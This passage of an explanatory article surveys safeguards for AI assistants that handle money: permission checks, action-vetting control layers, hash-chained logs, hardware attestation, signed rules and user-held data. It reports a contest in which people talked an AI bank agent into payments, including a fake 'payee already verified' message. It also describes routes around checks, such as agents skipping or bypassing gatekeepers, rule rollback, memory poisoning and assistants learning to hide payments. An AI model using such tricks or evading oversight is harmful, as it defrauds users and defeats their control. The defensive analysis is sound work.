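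In a benchmark of 1,000 requests, the online version took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide, excluding network travel time. A local version took 174 milliseconds because it had to start a separate program each time. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports at most 0.03 milliseconds for its own local check, so most of the delay comes from the surrounding software. These times are short compared with the seconds a language model usually takes.

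Uchibeke's company, APort, also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI bank agent into sending money. Under permissive rules, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, while all 879 attempts under the strictest rules failed and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. But the strictest rules didn't allow the agent to pay anyone, so this result shows only that the software enforced a total ban.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a more useful test, which replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models in a simulated bank, with and without the passport check. At the three middle levels, the agent could pay only approved recipients.

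| Three middle levels | Model alone | With passport check |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs that paid a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check blocked the forbidden payments and allowed the permitted ones. The models rarely made forbidden payments anyway, in about 0.2% of runs, and one contestant's session accounted for 67 of the 140 cases. The most successful trick was a fake message stating that the bank had already verified the payee. It worked on seven of the models but couldn't affect the passport check, which examines the actual recipient, not the conversation.

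Every request in the test came from an attacker, so the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate for ordinary users. It also didn't check whether payments to approved recipients were legitimate. Uchibeke has a commercial interest in the result but has published the data, so others can recalculate the main figures.

Version 1.0 of the passport checks each action separately, so a series of small payments, like the roofer's two instalments of £175, could exceed a total limit. A draft of the next version adds running totals. The passport also depends on the agent's software to call the check, and anyone who controls that software can skip the check.

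### Sovereign Agentic Loops

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) avoids this dependence by giving a separate control layer the only credentials that can change anything. The model proposes an action and gives a reason. The control layer checks the action against fixed rules, then checks the reason against the facts. For example, if the model proposes shutting down a server because its load is heavy, but the load is only 15%, the control layer rejects the proposal. If both checks pass, the control layer creates a credential for that action, which expires once the action is complete.

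The control layer also replaces real identifiers with temporary labels. A personal assistant could likewise work with "Account A" without ever receiving the account number. If the assistant asked to pay an electricity bill because it was overdue, the access layer could check the due date with the electricity company.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 simulated cloud-computing operations, such as deleting servers and changing permissions. The rules blocked 2,325 of the 2,500 unsafe operations, and the check on reasons caught the other 175. All 7,500 safe operations ran. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds.

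The test did not involve personal assistants, and the researchers put together both the rules and the unsafe operations, so a perfect score is weak evidence about attacks they didn't anticipate. An attacker who knows the facts may also find it easy to get past the check on reasons, for example with a forged electricity bill, which comes with a believable reason to pay it.

### Logs that reveal tampering

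The same system keeps what He and Yu call an Evidence Chain. Each entry records the proposed action, the reason, the decision and what the system did, along with a fingerprint of the previous entry. In simplified form,

$$h_t = H(e_t \,\|\, h_{t-1})$$

where *e<sub>t</sub>* is the new entry and *h<sub>t−1</sub>* is the previous fingerprint. If someone changes a January payment in the log from $840 to $84, January's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one in the next entry.

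Someone who controls the whole log could hide a change by recalculating every later fingerprint. The user can guard against this by keeping the latest fingerprint on a phone that this person can't access. The chain can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded, so the user still needs to compare the log with the bank statement.

The log is also useful for testing new rules. *Faramesh* describes checking past actions against them without running the agent again. A user thinking of lowering a payment limit from £200 to £100 could find out how many of last year's payments the new limit would have stopped.

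### Secure hardware and attestation

The maker of an assistant could publish a strict gatekeeper and run a weaker one on its servers. Secure hardware makes this easier to detect. It runs a program in an isolated area that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program loads, the hardware calculates the program's fingerprint and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains it. The user compares this fingerprint with one calculated from the published code.

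Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this method to prove that an OpenClaw agent's answers had gone through a particular gatekeeper. They changed the gatekeeper's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100, and verification detected the change every time. The gatekeepers and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower in secure hardware, and the server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

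An attestation proves that a gatekeeper ran, but not that it worked. One gatekeeper in the experiment missed 46% of unsafe content, and the attestation would have been just as valid for those misses. That gatekeeper's model also ran on another company's servers, so the attestation covered the program that called the model but not the model itself. Users can verify only published code, and publishing the code also lets a dishonest developer practise getting past the gatekeeper.

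The hardware takes the fingerprint when the program loads, so the fingerprint doesn't reflect anything the assistant learns afterwards. This suits a gatekeeper with fixed weights, but an assistant that trains on its user's reactions may behave differently a few days later. A developer could take a new fingerprint after every update, but any update changes the fingerprint completely, so it can't show whether the assistant has learned to spell a friend's name or to hide payments. Even with fixed weights, the assistant's behaviour can change if it reads notes it wrote after the program loaded.

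Jin and colleagues load the agent after the hardware has taken the gatekeeper's fingerprint, so the attestation doesn't cover the agent. They warn that an agent able to run commands inside the isolated area might bypass the gatekeeper, and suggest limiting the agent to text that can't run as code. An OpenClaw assistant that writes its own skills would break that limit, so it would have to run outside the gatekeeper's isolated area.

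### Signed rules and gatekeepers

An attacker who can't forge the gatekeeper's signature might try to change its rules instead. To prevent this, the maker could sign a release containing a version number and the fingerprints of the gatekeeper's weights and the ethical floor. The user would sign their personal rules separately. The gatekeeper would not start if any file did not match, and every approval would include the version numbers, so the log would record which rules applied.

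Old releases would still have valid signatures, so if the March rules allowed gift cards and the April rules banned them, an attacker could reinstall the March version. To prevent this, the access layer should record the newest version it has accepted and reject anything older. It could also use attestation to confirm that the gatekeeper's signing key belongs to the current release.

The same method would let the user add to the rules without giving the assistant permission to edit them. To accept a change suggested by the assistant, the user would sign a new version of the rules on a phone. Signatures would help less with the Superego's marketplace, because they could show who published a creed but not whether it contained a hidden instruction.

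### An examiner in secure hardware

Secure hardware could also protect the process that teaches an assistant about its user. Sun, Florescu and colleagues (2025) propose an "AI school" for personal assistants in *GOD model* (GOD stands for "Guardian of Data"). The assistant runs on the user's own device, while an examiner in secure hardware sets it questions and grades the answers. Easy questions test facts, such as the subject of the latest email, and harder ones test tasks, such as planning a surprise party within a budget. The examiner can check answers against the user's accounts but releases only grades and summaries.

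The planned next phase would add training. A larger model in the secure hardware would demonstrate tasks for the assistant to copy, and another would reward helpful suggestions and penalise intrusive ones. Attestation could show that the published teacher model trained the assistant, but not that the training was good, because a teacher model that rewards user satisfaction could still train the assistant to flatter users.

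The proposed grades also encourage the assistant to use a lot of private data. One example of the scoring formula is

$$\text{score} = 0.3\,C + 0.5\,Q + 0.2\,F$$

where *C* is the share of available data sources the assistant uses, *Q* is the quality of its answers and *F* is how recent its data is. An assistant that uses only two of five sources loses 0.18 points compared with one that uses all five, even if its answers are just as good. This conflicts with the aim of a capability token, which is to give the assistant only the access a task requires.

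### Personal data under the user's control

Security expert Bruce Schneier's December 2025 essay *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* proposes a personal data store separate from any AI system, so that the AI company does not control it. Users would decide which parts each assistant can read, withdraw access quickly and see who has accessed the data. The store could hold emails, purchases, conclusions other systems have drawn about the user, and perhaps the weights of a personal model.

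Much of the argument concerns integrity, which means keeping data accurate and protected from unauthorised changes. An attacker who adds "the user always pays this contractor" to an assistant's memory may do more harm than one who only reads it. A user with a separate store could find the false entry and remove it. Users of OpenAI's dots currently can't do this with individual memories. Separation would also let the user change assistants without starting again.

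A reader replied that the store isn't enough if the assistant still decides who may see what. Capability tokens could help because the store itself would enforce the limits. An assistant planning a dinner might get a token for the calendar and food allergies but not for bank records.

User control helps less when an assistant applies a true memory in the wrong context, such as the memory that a user likes to skim novels. The essay presents requirements rather than a tested system. Schneier works at Inrupt, which develops technology for user-controlled data.

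### Wrong approvals, lost keys and broken hardware

A signature proves that someone with the right key approved an action, but not that the approval was wise. A signature system would have carried out every dangerous command that the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved. Yu and colleagues state that the system executes a dangerous request if the user signs it. Of the two signatures on the electricity payment, the assistant's only identifies the sender, so it doesn't add a second opinion on the payment.

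The approval screen therefore has to show every detail that affects what the user is approving. If it displays "Electricity company, $84" but leaves out the account number, the user could sign a payment to a thief's account. The screen also has to run outside the assistant's control. Otherwise, the assistant could display one request and have the user sign another.

Anyone who steals the gatekeeper's private key can approve anything until someone revokes the key. Losing a key is also a risk. In SUDP, deleting a passkey makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, so a user needs a second one. Suppose, for illustration, that each device has a 4% chance per year of being lost and a 1% chance of being used by a thief, and that these events are independent for each device. If either of two devices can approve payments, the chance of losing both is 0.16%, but the chance that a thief can approve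 a payment rises to about 2%. If every payment needs both devices, the thief's chance falls to 0.01%, but the user's chance of being locked out rises to about 7.8%. In practice the losses may not be independent, because one stolen bag could contain both devices.

A sensible compromise is to accept either device for small bills and require both for large transfers. The user also needs a way to recover access through the bank, without the assistant or its keys.

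Secure hardware can fail too. The access layer has to decrypt the bank password to use it, and an attacker who can read its memory at that moment can steal the password. Hardware isolation is meant to prevent this, but users have to trust the chip's maker or the cloud company that runs it. If an attacker extracted the hardware's signing key, they could produce valid attestations for a gatekeeper that never ran. Spending limits at the bank would still cap the loss, because the bank enforces them on its own computers.
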